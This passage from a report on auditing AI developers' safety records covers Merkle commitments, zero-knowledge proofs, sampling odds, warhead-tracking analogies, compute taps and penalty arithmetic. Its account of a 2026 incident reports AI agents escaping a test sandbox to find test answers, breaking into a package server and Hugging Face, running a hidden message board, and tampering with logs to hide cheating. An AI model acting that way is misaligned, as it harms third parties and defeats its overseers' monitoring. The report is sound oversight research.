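The developer must also convince the auditor that it has a solution without revealing the solution. Its software commits to all the hidden values and then answers questions about them at random points. A developer with a wrong solution would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer, and random masks prevent the answers from revealing the values. In practice the software generates the questions with the Fiat–Shamir transform, which is safe for this purpose but not for drawing a sample.

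Most of the equations in a record proof come from hashing. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship* gives about 25,000 equations for one SHA-256 hash inside a proof, compared with about 250 for Poseidon, a hash function designed for this use. Checking a leaf and its 13 sibling hashes therefore takes at least 350,000 equations with SHA-256 but only about 3,500 with Poseidon. A developer that may want such proofs later should publish a second root built with Poseidon from the start, and keep the SHA-256 root because cryptographers have studied Poseidon for far less time.

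Small rules already take little computation to prove. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) replaces the hidden location of a photograph with a proof about it. A proof made with the Groth16 proof system takes 0.29 seconds to generate and occupies 256 bytes. However, Groth16 needs a separate setup ceremony for every rule, and anybody who kept the secret numbers from a ceremony could forge proofs. The project therefore uses PLONK, which needs only one ceremony for all rules up to a certain size. PLONK proofs occupy 768 bytes and take 220 milliseconds to check.

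*ShadowPath* (2026) comes closer to an audit of committed records because it proves the status of a credential held in a committed dataset. On two current phones, proving took about three seconds with Groth16, and 39 and 55 seconds with PLONK. *zk-X509* (2026) proves that somebody holds a valid digital certificate, which resembles proving that an authorised person signed an approval. It uses a system that can prove the results of ordinary programs, and proving takes about five minutes on a laptop.

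At these speeds the developer would not need to sample, because it could make a proof for each of the 5,000 records. That would take a little over four hours at three seconds per proof, or about 17 days on one laptop at five minutes per proof. The auditor would then catch every record that broke the rule, even a single early approval, without seeing any of the records' contents.

### Proofs about AI models

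A proof about dates and signatures does not show that the score in a record is true. The developer could also prove that the committed model produced the committed answers, but such proofs require much more computation.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues showed in 2024 that proofs could cover a model's training. In their system, ZkAudit, the developer commits to its training data and its model, and proves that training on those data produced that model. An auditor can then name any calculation on the data or the model, and the developer returns the result with a proof. They reported three kinds of audit:

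| Audit | Question | Cost of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Does a film recommender rank an item lower than it should? | $10.59 |
| Copyright | Do any of 1,020 training images resemble a protected one? | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How would recommendations change after different training? | $8,456 |

The censorship audit used random sampling inside the proof. The system compared the item with 14,979 others to estimate its rank to within one percentage point, or with 600 to estimate it to within five, for $0.42. The counterfactual audit was expensive because the developer had to prove two complete training runs. Verification took about 10 milliseconds per proof.

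The ZkAudit experiments used small models, either image classifiers or a simple recommender. Proving one training step on one image took between 47 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on numerical precision. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture but not its weights, and it does not detect deliberately corrupted training data.

Proofs have since come to need less computation, though they still need a lot. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, measured proofs for small models in a compliance setting, such as a bank proving that an approved model produced a credit score. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected published figures on the computation needed for language models, but warn that these come from different hardware and security levels and are not directly comparable.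 *Sable* (2026) reports proofs for a larger language model on a single graphics card.

| What the proof covers | Model size (parameters) | Time to make it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction from a table of data | 110 | 0.4 to 0.6 seconds | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| One image classification | 3.5 million | 7.8 seconds | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 13 minutes | Xia and colleagues |
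| One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes | Xia and colleagues |
| One pass over about 4,000 tokens, contents not hidden | 32 billion | 92 seconds | *Sable* |

The fine-tuning proofs take about a thousand times as long as the training step. The first *Sable* proof on a new machine takes about 24 extra minutes of preparation. *Sable* does not yet have a zero-knowledge mode, so its proofs show that the calculation is correct but do not guarantee that it stays secret.

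Suppose an evaluation run has 250 transcripts of 2,048 tokens each. At 13 minutes per transcript, proving the run for a 13-billion-parameter model would take one graphics card more than two days. Proving all 4,000 evaluation runs in the quarter would take one card about 25 years. Frontier models are probably much larger, and the transcripts of AI agents much longer. One company claims 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, which would cut the time for a run to under three hours, but Xia and colleagues note that this figure comes from the company's own blog post.

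Published times can also leave out part of the work. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well a committed language model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses. Its reported times are sums of separate benchmarks for each operation, run on synthetic data, rather than the time for one complete proof. Memory is another limit. When Xia and colleagues proved a fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model, the proof needed more than the 40 gigabytes on one graphics card but finished in 327 seconds on a card with 80 gigabytes.

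For now, proofs about AI models are practical only for a few short answers. An auditor checking whole evaluation runs would do better to use a trusted copy of the model, as in DiFR, or sealed hardware. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a slowdown of 1.05 to 2.13 times for image models in older sealed hardware. With sealed hardware, however, a flaw in the chip would expose the data and invalidate the results.

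### Which safety rules a proof can cover

Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that a proof covers a precise statement about a computation, and that an auditor still has to decide whether the statement satisfies the regulation. Safety frameworks contain some rules that a computer can check and some that it can't.

| Rule | Can the developer prove it? | What an auditor still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
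| The test came before the approval | Yes | Whether the dates are true |
| The score was below the threshold in force | Yes | Whether the test was hard enough |
| An authorised person signed | Yes | Whether that person read the evidence |
| Every exception ended on time | Yes | Whether the reason justified the exception |
| Staff escalated each incident within 72 hours | Yes | Whether they graded its severity correctly |
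| The test brought out the model's full abilities | No | The whole question |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | No | The whole question |

Proofs would let an auditor stop checking dates and signatures by hand and spend the 790 hours on the last column. Random openings would still be necessary for that column, because a false score can satisfy the threshold rule just as a true one can.

A valid proof can also support a misleading claim. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* found that six of nine published schemes for certifying AI models were at least partly vulnerable to a company that sees the test data before committing to its model. Every proof is correct because the company trains the model as it claims, but on data it has designed to do well on the test.

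A company could also commit to an approved model and keep proving things about it while serving customers a different one, as Scaramuzza and colleagues acknowledge. The auditor could compare the committed model's answers with those that customers receive, or require the company's servers to attest which model they have loaded.

### Warhead passports

The United States and Russia might one day agree to limit all their nuclear warheads, but neither would hand over a full list of where each one is. *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System* (Brown, 2023) describes a possible solution that combines hashed records, selective openings and zero-knowledge proofs. A team at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, with funding from the US State Department, demonstrated it to 25 officials and experts in December 2022.

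The team invented 50 warheads, 25 for each country, and wrote a "passport" for each. Each entry gives the time, the warhead's place, status and main components, what staff did to it, who escorted it, and a random string that serves as a salt. One invented Russian warhead has 27 entries from 2017 to 2022. Each country would send the other a hash of every passport and update the hashes as warheads moved.

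The other side could then issue data challenges, asking for particular entries to be opened. The team prepared 50 examples. A country might ask about a place and date for which it has an old satellite photograph, without revealing that the photograph exists. If the opened entry matches the hash and agrees with the photograph, that country gains some confidence in the entries that remain closed. The two countries could also agree to keep some data closed for years. A zero-knowledge proof checked several dozen rules about the format of the passports without opening them.

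A safety auditor could use targeted challenges in the same way. If a former employee reports that staff approved a model in May without a test, the auditor can demand all the May approvals without mentioning the employee. But targeted challenges cannot replace the random draw, because the other side may guess what a satellite could have seen and keep only those entries accurate.

The exchange Brown describes reveals the total number of declared warheads, just as a Merkle root published with its record count reveals the number of records. Some participants worried that the entries about escorts could help foreign intelligence services. The system would track only warheads that a country had declared, and the team expected that a treaty would still need physical inspections. According to Brown's account, nobody had yet tried to break the system.

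Perry and Zhukov, who had both worked on the demonstration, developed it into a full protocol in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). The protocol chains together the commitments for each warhead over its whole life. Each commitment combines an American and a Russian hash function, so neither government has to trust the other's cryptography. A Chinese and an American AI developer under a common audit could combine their own national hash standards in the same way.

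## Records that were never committed

The warhead passports in the American demonstration covered only the warheads that a country chose to declare. Similarly, a Merkle root fixes only the records that the developer put into the tree. If staff skipped a test and wrote nothing down, or somebody deleted the file before the quarter closed, the published root is still valid and every opening still matches it, but the auditor's sample can't include the missing record.

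### Why a larger sample does not help

An auditor who samples m of the n committed records cannot select an omitted record, however large m is. The probability of finding at least one bad record is P = 1 − C(n−k, m) / C(n, m), where k is the number of bad records in the committed set and neither n nor k includes omitted records.

Suppose the developer has 25 bad records among its 5,000. If it commits them all, a sample of 200 includes at least one with probability 0.64. If it leaves out 20 of them, the probability falls to 0.19. If it leaves out all 25, the 4,975 committed records include no bad ones, and the audit finds nothing even if the auditor opens them all.

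Leaving a record out is therefore easier than any other way of cheating described so far, because the developer doesn't have to hope the sample misses it or forge a convincing replacement. A stricter audit makes omission more tempting, since the committed records get more scrutiny. The upper bound that the auditor calculates from a clean sample also covers only the committed records.

An auditor can call a record missing only if some rule requires it to exist. If the company's framework requires a written approval for every release, a release without one is a breach. If it requires only that senior staff consider the risks, they can do so in conversation and leave no record. Even under a clear rule, a record can be missing because staff deleted it to conceal something, because they settled the matter by phone and wrote nothing down, or because nobody at the company knows that the event took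 place.

### Starting from the event

To find a missing record, the auditor has to start from an event it knows about from another source and demand the matching record, as financial auditors do when they compare shipping documents with recorded sales.

The auditor should collect its list of events privately during the quarter and show it only after the developer has published the root. Otherwise, the developer could write records for exactly those events before committing. The auditor can also publish a hash of the list before then, so that the developer can't later accuse it of adding events after seeing the files. Once the auditor shows the list, the developer has until a deadline to open a matching record for each event, with an inclusion proof, and records that staff write after seeing the list don't count.

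| Outside trace | Record the auditor demands | Who holds the trace |
|---|---|---|
| A model appears in the developer's public service | Release approval and the tests it cites | Customers |
| Another company reports an intrusion | Incident report | The victim |
| A cloud company bills for a month of training | Record of the training run | The cloud company |
| An outside evaluator reports odd behaviour | Incident report and the staff response | The evaluator |
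| An employee says that a test was skipped | The exception that allowed it | The employee |

A simple model, made up here for illustration, gives the power of this test. Suppose the developer left out u matters that it should have recorded, and each of them left an outside trace with probability f. Suppose also that outsiders hold traces of T of the developer's activities in the quarter, most of them properly recorded, and that the auditor picks t of these traces at random. The auditor catches a given omission only if it left a trace and the auditor picked that trace, which has a probability of about f × t/T. The chance of catching at least one is then

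P ≈ 1 − (1 − f × t/T)^u.

Suppose 20 records were omitted, each omission had a 10% chance of leaving a trace, and 500 traces exist in total. An auditor who checks 60 traces catches an omission with probability 0.21. Checking all 500 raises this to 0.88, and further work can't raise it more because the other omissions left no trace to check.

| Share of omissions that leave a trace (f) | 1 omission | 5 omissions | 20 omissions |
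|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.97 | Almost 1 |

These are the chances when the auditor checks every trace. Nobody knows f, because an auditor can't count the omissions that left no trace.

If the auditor checks 60 randomly chosen traces and the developer opens a matching record for every one, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the activities that leave traces lack a record. This bound doesn't extend to all of the developer's activities, because those that leave traces are not a random sample. Releases always leave traces, while a model that staff use only inside the company may leave none. Journalists and victims notice the events that do damage. Most importantly, the developer knows which activities are likely to leave traces. A developer that wants to hide something will file careful records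 of whatever customers can see and leave out what they can't, so f is probably lower for the omitted matters than for the recorded ones.

An auditor with two sources of traces can use the overlap between them to estimate roughly how many omissions both have missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking a catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch. Suppose staff reports reveal six omissions and cloud bills reveal four, with two on both lists. Staff reported two of the four omissions on the bills, which suggests that they report about half of all omissions. There are therefore probably about 12 omissions, of which the auditor knows eight. The estimate assumes that the two sources are independent, and it is very rough with numbers this small. A developer would evade both sources if it kept a project off its usual cloud account and restricted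 it to three loyal employees.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, evidence found outside a frontier developer led back to it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had detected the intrusion itself and reconstructed it from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it did not know which model was behind the attack.

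The attackers were OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in a supposedly isolated environment, and they broke out to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July. Its August technical report gives the internal history, which can be compared with the information outsiders had at each point.

| Date | Inside OpenAI | Trace held outside |
|---|---|---|
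| 26 May | Agents get internet access through a flaw in Artifactory, a server that supplies software packages. Around this time an internal team notices some disallowed access | A repository that agents created on Hugging Face with other people's credentials |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking evaluation. The on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | None reported |
| 5–6 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of Artifactory, and report the flaw to its maker, JFrog | JFrog's copy of the notice |
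| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face's logs |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected its data | Hugging Face's public disclosure |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own investigation with the breach | Matching credentials and a server name in Hugging Face's findings |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how the connection came about. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials while investigating a separate alert and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attackers had used them.

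This example is hypothetical, because OpenAI had published no commitment. If an auditor had asked OpenAI on 17 July for the record matching the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would have said it had none, and as far as it knew that would have been true. An unmatched trace can therefore mean that the developer's monitoring failed, so the auditor has to ask again later. The public disclosure also did not name the developer, so an auditor would have had to ask every developer, or read Hugging Face's logs and recognise OpenAI's server name in them.

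The test would have been more useful after 21 July, because the trace then led to earlier records. The auditor could have asked for the alert of 27 June and the advice not to stop the run. If OpenAI had committed its second-quarter records on 30 June, the auditor could have checked whether that entry was under the root. A random draw would probably have missed it, but an auditor who knew the date could have demanded it directly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew public attention to these missed signals, but OpenAI had disclosed them itself, so the case is not evidence of concealment. It does suggest that the rules should define safety records by their content, since a note by on-call security staff might never reach the folder labelled "safety". According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the agents'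 improvised message board in early July, or of its significance.

The same report also describes how models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs so that the evaluator wouldn't notice them cheating. A developer could therefore commit honestly to everything on its disks and still leave out records that its agents had altered or removed. Hashing each entry as the system writes it, on a machine the agents can't reach, would help.

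OpenAI agents had also written to DSEwiki, a wiki for German software developers. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there, on a site with about 20 edits in the previous decade, and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had stayed quiet about the episode for weeks. OpenAI then promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour. An auditor could have demanded the internal incident record and its date, but without a disclosure rule in force at the time, the delay would have been hard to count as a breach.

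Outside evaluators also keep their own dated records. According to OpenAI's account of incidents during third-party testing, the UK AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and Irregular, a security testing company, notified OpenAI of a separate incident on 29 July. An auditor could check whether OpenAI's files contain a matching entry for each incident.

Some traces of unauthorised AI activity may never be connected to anybody. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents and is searching about 50 petabytes of data to find its full extent, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Many of those organisations presumably had signs of the activity in their own logs. An auditor who relied on press reports would have started with only a few of these cases.

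Official incident reports won't fill the gap either. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, say that the laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face case. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires, among other things, that the model deceived its developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Even when a report is required, it needs little more than a date and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena list what an outsider would still want to know, including whether the company had seen similar incidents before and how long it took to detect this one. Dated internal records could answer both questions.

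### A leaf for every square of the map

A better commitment can remove a weakness in the reverse test. With an ordinary Merkle tree, the developer can prove that a record is in the set but has no short way to prove that one is absent. When asked about a suspicious event, it can open a vaguely related record and argue that this is the match.

Arms control researchers solved a version of this problem for treaty declarations. A state that agrees to disarm has to declare all its sites, but a full list would also serve as a target list for the other side. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, proposed that states commit to their warhead inventories early and reveal entries as needed. Two years later Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step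 Verification*, worked out a design for North Korea. (Felten is the computer scientist behind the airport checkpoint example.)

They lay a grid over the country, from 37.5° to 43.5° north and 124° to 131° east, with one point for every minute of latitude and longitude. That makes 7 × 6 × 60 × 60 = 151,200 points, each representing a patch of roughly one mile by one mile. A point's coordinates, written as 18 binary digits, give the path from the root of a Merkle tree to a leaf, with 0 for one branch and 1 for the other, so every point has exactly one leaf. The leaf holds a commitment to the details of the nuclear site at that point, or to "nothing" if there is no site, and the two kinds of commitment look the same from outside.

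North Korea would publish only the root. Suppose the United States later sees suspicious trucks on a satellite photograph. It sends the coordinates, and North Korea has to open only the leaf for those coordinates, with a proof of 18 hashes. If the leaf lists a site, an inspector can visit in due course to check the details. If the leaf contains "nothing", a special inspection has to show that nothing forbidden is going on. North Korea can't claim that it had declared the site in a different leaf, because the coordinates determine the leaf's position in the tree.

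The state can still lie by committing to "nothing" for a location where it stores warheads. But this leaves a specific, permanent false record, which anyone who learns of the store can expose. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk would give North Korea a reason to make a complete declaration from the start.

The details of each site are nested, so a state can reveal the site's location and type first and the number of warheads just before an inspection. Each entry also contains a random number from the inspectors, which proves that the state made the commitment after receiving the number and didn't reuse an old commitment. The state can repeat the declaration at regular intervals and sign a chain of commitments, much as the imaginary developer does each quarter.

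Random sampling fits this design badly because Philippe and colleagues expect only 100 to 200 declared sites, which leaves nearly all the leaves empty. Even with 200 sites, an inspector who drew 200 points at random would have only a 23% chance of hitting a declared site. They say that picking sites at random would increase American confidence, but to do this efficiently the inspector would have to draw from the declared sites. North Korea might prefer to choose the order itself and start with sites that are already known.

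For maps too large to give every point a leaf, Philippe and colleagues point to other cryptographic structures such as zero-knowledge sets. A zero-knowledge set lets someone commit to a collection and later prove that a particular item is or isn't in it, without revealing anything about the other items.

### What could serve as a developer's map

Philippe and colleagues were writing about weapons, so applying their grid to an AI developer's safety records is an extrapolation, and nobody is known to have tried it. With geography, the state doesn't decide which coordinates exist, and an outsider who spots something can work out which leaf to ask about. A substitute would need both properties.

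| Possible map | Who decides which squares exist | What points an outsider to a square | What can still go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release numbers | The developer | The version label customers see | Changes made without a new number |
| Every model paired with every required test | The framework sets the tests, the developer lists the models | A model's name | Models that staff use under no public name |
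| Every training run | The developer, when it registers a run | A bill or a staff report | Runs that nobody registered |
| Every computing cluster, hour by hour | The machines and the calendar | A date and a location | Work that uses no cluster |

Pairing models with tests is the easiest approach to adopt. Suppose the developer has 15 models in use and its framework requires ten tests for each. The map then has 150 entries, few enough for the auditor to open them all. If staff skipped the biological evaluation of one model, the developer still has to put something in that entry. It can write "not done", a bad record that the auditor is certain to open. It can invent a result, which the auditor may expose by regrading the transcripts. Or it can leave the whole model off the list, but then anyone who knows of the model can ask for its entries.

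Requiring an entry for every listed model lets an auditor sample cases where a record would otherwise be missing. The weak point is then the list itself, which may leave out models. An auditor can check the list of released models against what customers use. For internal models, the check depends on information from staff or from the computing hardware.

An auditor can look for records that were never committed by sampling a developer's machine time. Suppose the developer runs 20 clusters. Over a 91-day quarter, that makes 43,680 cluster-hours, and a Merkle tree with one leaf for each has proofs of 16 hashes. Each leaf lists the jobs that ran in that hour, with the hash of each job's record, or records that the cluster was idle. A randomness beacon can then select 200 cluster-hours, and the auditor asks what the machines were doing in each.

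If staff secretly trained a model on one cluster for five days, the run would fill 120 squares, and a sample of 200 would include at least one of them with probability 0.42. A secret two-hour evaluation would fill two squares, and the sample would include at least one of them less than 1% of the time. The developer will have entered something false in those squares, so to detect the activity even when one is sampled, the auditor needs a record that the developer doesn't control, such as the cloud company's job log or the cluster's electricity meter.

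Comparing total chip-hours is a cruder check. If a cloud company billed the developer for 10 million chip-hours and the committed runs add up to 9.4 million, the auditor can ask about the other 600,000. Some of it will be idle time, crashed jobs and repairs. But 600,000 chip-hours is also what 5,000 chips use in five days. An auditor who accepts a 6% gap as normal would therefore miss a hidden training run of that size, and would not notice a missing evaluation that used 100 chip-hours.

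### Taking the commitment out of the developer's hands

All these maps still rely on the developer to fill in the squares. Some researchers have proposed that a device make the commitment instead. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system for checking compliance with an AI agreement between rival states, such as the United States and China. This setting is more difficult than a domestic audit because each side assumes the other's government and companies are working together to cheat or steal secrets.

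The system puts a network tap on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside world. The tap copies the passing traffic and hashes it in slices, without distinguishing between user questions, model answers and software updates. Only the hashes leave the building. The data centre's owner keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and supplies a manifest matching the hashes to files.

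Later the inspector picks hashes at random, and the owner has to bring the matching data to an isolated room inside the data centre. There, at least three computers each check the data against the hashes. One is trusted by the owner, one by the inspector and one by a third party. The computers then repeat the recorded computation and test whether it followed the rules. They release only a minimal verdict, and only if they agree.

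Missing data, or data that don't match the hash, count as an outright failure. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the two sides investigate, because the cause may be a false claim or a technical fault.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. A glass fibre splitter, which has no electronics to tamper with, gives the owner a copy of everything the tap sends out. The owner then recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap isn't leaking secrets. Cankaya cites a related design, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, in which processors that aren't mutually trusted double-check the hashes.

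The committed set in Cankaya is whatever crossed the cable, so the owner does not decide which records it contains. The sampling arithmetic is the same as in other audits. After 3,000 random checks without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records break the rules. The bound covers all the traffic through the tap, including anything the owner would have preferred to leave out. Work escapes only if it runs on machines without a tap or sends its results by another route. Data centres are harder to hide than files because they need land, chips and a great deal of electricity.

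In the Hugging Face case, a tap on the outbound link of OpenAI's research environment would also have hashed the attack traffic as it left, whether or not anybody at OpenAI had noticed the attack. It would not have raised an alarm, because this kind of tap only hashes traffic. But in August an auditor could have demanded the traffic from 11 July, provided that OpenAI had kept it.

The design is a draft that Cankaya published to invite corrections, and several parts of it don't exist yet. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be installable in weeks or months. The open difficulties include these:

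- Hidden channels. The owner might smuggle results past the tap by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold such channels below kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, it would take 25 years to send a 100-gigabyte model, but the text of a secret evaluation could get out at about 60 tokens a second.
- Training. The servers in a training run exchange huge volumes of numbers over fast internal networks. The taps would have to enclose the whole cluster, or else sample those internal links, which engineers have yet to show is practical at full speed.
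- Unexplained traffic. The scheme works best if the auditor can account for everything that leaves the servers, but much of the traffic has nothing to do with running models, and its actual composition is unknown.
- Ambiguous mismatches. A failed check doesn't show whether the owner cheated or a cosmic ray flipped a bit. If the inspector excuses every mismatch, a cheat can always plead a malfunction, and if it excuses none, false alarms will soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya leaves the procedure for settling this to negotiators.

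Resource accounting would support the taps. By repeating sampled work, an auditor can estimate how much of each machine's memory and computing capacity the declared jobs needed, and compare that with the machine's output. The auditor can also test for spare capacity by filling a machine's memory with random data and requesting randomly chosen pieces of the data under a time limit. If the data fill the memory, no hidden program can be stored there. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours for their disks.

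A domestic audit could probably need much less. If a developer rents its computers, the cloud company already knows when each job started and ended and how many chips it used. The cloud company could publish a daily root over those job logs, and the auditor could draw jobs from its list and demand the developer's matching records. This too is a suggestion, not an existing scheme. It would be cheap, but it relies on a company that is paid by the developer, and it wouldn't work for a developer that owns its data centres.

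Taps and job logs do not record decisions. An executive can approve a release in a conversation that no machine hashes. For approvals, exceptions and risk assessments, the auditor still has to start from something it can see, such as a model in use, and ask who allowed it.

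## Penalties, legal powers and auditors

An auditor may find a model in use with no approval on file, or a bad record in the random sample. Either finding changes the developer's behaviour only if the developer loses something as a result. How well an audit deters violations depends on the probability of detection and the size of the loss, so a higher probability of detection allows a smaller penalty for the same deterrence.

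### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a developer can gain an amount G by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a model a month before its tests are finished. The audit detects the violation with probability P. If it does, the developer forfeits the gain and also loses R, which includes fines, lost customers and damage to its reputation. The expected value of cheating is

(1 − P) × G − P × R.

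A developer that keeps the rule gains and loses nothing, so cheating doesn't pay if this value is zero or less. That happens when

P ≥ G / (G + R).

Karamuk and colleagues base their deterrence condition for a single bad item on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime and punishment. Solved for the loss, the condition is R ≥ G × (1 − P)/P, where R is what the developer loses if the item is detected, G is what it gains if the item is not, and P is the probability of detection. The loss must be at least 9 times the gain at a detection probability of 10%, and at least 19 times at 5%. In a plain draw of 200 records from 5,000, a single bad approval has a 4% chance of being selected, so the loss must be at least 24 times the gain.

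If an early release is worth $200 million to the developer, a loss of 24 times that is $4.8 billion. If the auditor instead opens every approval and recognises 80% of the bad ones, a loss of $50 million is enough. Changing the sampling plan is much easier than finding a regulator willing to impose a multibillion-dollar penalty.

The formula assumes that a developer forfeits its gain when an audit exposes a violation. A quarterly audit often comes too late for that, because customers have already paid for two months of access. If the developer keeps the gain, the condition becomes R ≥ G/P, and the required loss is 25 times the gain instead of 24. The difference is small for one violation but grows with the number of violations. In the next table, each violation brings the same gain, and the last two columns give the required loss as a multiple of the gain from one violation.

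| Violations in 5,000 records | P, with 200 opened | Loss needed if the developer forfeits its gains | Loss needed if it keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 24 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 22 | 27 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 14 | 39 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 7 | 57 |

If the regulator takes back the gains from violations, a penalty large enough to deter one violation also deters 50. If it doesn't, a flat penalty of 25 times the gain from one violation makes a single violation unprofitable but leaves 25 violations profitable. The regulator should therefore either recover the gains or increase the penalty with the number of violations.

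These figures also assume a single draw. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if a developer can secretly redraw five times, a detection probability of 10% requires a loss of at least 99,999 times the gain.

### Where the model is too simple

The formula assumes the developer is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome. A company that expects to win or lose its market within a year may accept a gamble that is bad on average, while one about to sell shares to the public may refuse a good one. A company also cannot lose more than it has. A developer worth $1 billion has no more to fear from a $4.8 billion loss than from a $1 billion loss, so only a higher detection probability would deter it.

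The developer also has to know the penalty and expect it to be imposed. If the regulator acts on only half of the auditor's findings, a detection probability of 10% is effectively 5%, and the loss needed to deter cheating rises from 9 to 19 times the gain. Delay also weakens the threat. A company that discounts the future by 20% a year values a fine due in three years at only 58% of its face value. Cankaya notes that deterrence works only if the consequences of cheating arrive in time.

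A fine on a company may not deter the employees who make its decisions. A product manager might earn a large bonus for launching on schedule and pay none of the fine. The company can change this by withdrawing the bonus when an audit finds that the launch broke a rule, and by making a named executive sign each approval. Penalties can't stop an engineer from forgetting to run a test, but a fine can encourage the company to build a release process that makes forgetting harder.

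False alarms make the penalty less effective too. Let e be the probability that the regulator penalises a developer that did nothing wrong. Honesty then also has an expected cost, e × R, and the condition becomes

(P − e) × R ≥ (1 − P) × G.

With P at 10% and e at 5%, the loss must be 18 times the gain to deter a violation, compared with 9 times if e were zero. If e equals P, no penalty is large enough, because the developer is as likely to be punished for obeying the rules as for breaking them.

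### Policing a party that must never be caught

Cankaya, whose system for checking AI agreements between rival states relies on random sampling, argues that such states can be policed with few resources. The argument uses the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell's concept of a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. An openly hostile party can keep attacking after it is noticed, but a covert one fails the first time anyone notices. The defender can therefore deter a covert adversary by making each attack risky enough, without having to block every one.

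Checking a random sample takes little computing power. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 AI chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If 100 of those chips were dedicated to proving that randomly selected answers came from the declared computation, they could check about 11,000 requests a day at the published speed for a 13-billion-parameter model. If none failed, auditors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. Checking a model 100 times larger would take about ten times as many chips to reach the same bound.

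But 0.028% of 17 billion is 4.8 million requests. If a cheat needed only 1,000 forbidden requests a day, the checks would have about a 21% chance of selecting at least one within a year. The argument is strongest for violations that have to be large or frequent to be useful.

A frontier developer resembles a covert adversary in some ways, because it sells to businesses and governments that might leave if it were caught falsifying a safety test. Whether one detection would drive customers away depends on how others interpret it, and detections are harder to interpret for safety records than for cryptographic hashes. If an honest but careless developer has 25 clerical errors among its 5,000 records, a simple random sample of 200 has a 64% chance of including at least one. Adding one forged approval raises the chance of finding at least one bad record only to 65%. A customer who learned only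 that the developer had failed the audit would therefore know almost nothing about whether it had forged anything.

Cankaya's 2026 draft uses AI agents to inspect sampled work, and commenters pointed out that these agents will sometimes flag innocent activity. One commenter argued that a cheat could hide its violations among these false alarms until the inspectors learned to ignore them. The commenter thought no escalation procedure could fix this, because the detector's error rate limits what anybody can conclude from a flag. The draft calls for testing in advance to identify typical false positives.

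Another commenter questioned whether deterrence would work on the AI model itself. The threat of detection deters a party that cares about what happens to it afterwards, and a misaligned model may not care. Such a model might also do harm through approved channels, leaving records that match their hashes and pass every format check. A fine would give the company a reason to control its models but would not deter the models directly.

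Other commenters pointed to computing that the scheme doesn't cover. One objection was that a government and its companies could defeat the scheme by colluding to build data centres that the other side didn't know about. Cankaya agreed, calling the problem important but out of scope and more political than technical. Another objection was that the slow, repeatable calculations needed for checking would push both honest and forbidden work onto unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that common software for running models already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for running models but not for training them.

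### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, divides audits into four AI Assurance Levels. It recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

| Level | Length and access | What the audit cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; one system, through its programming interface, and a little internal information | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
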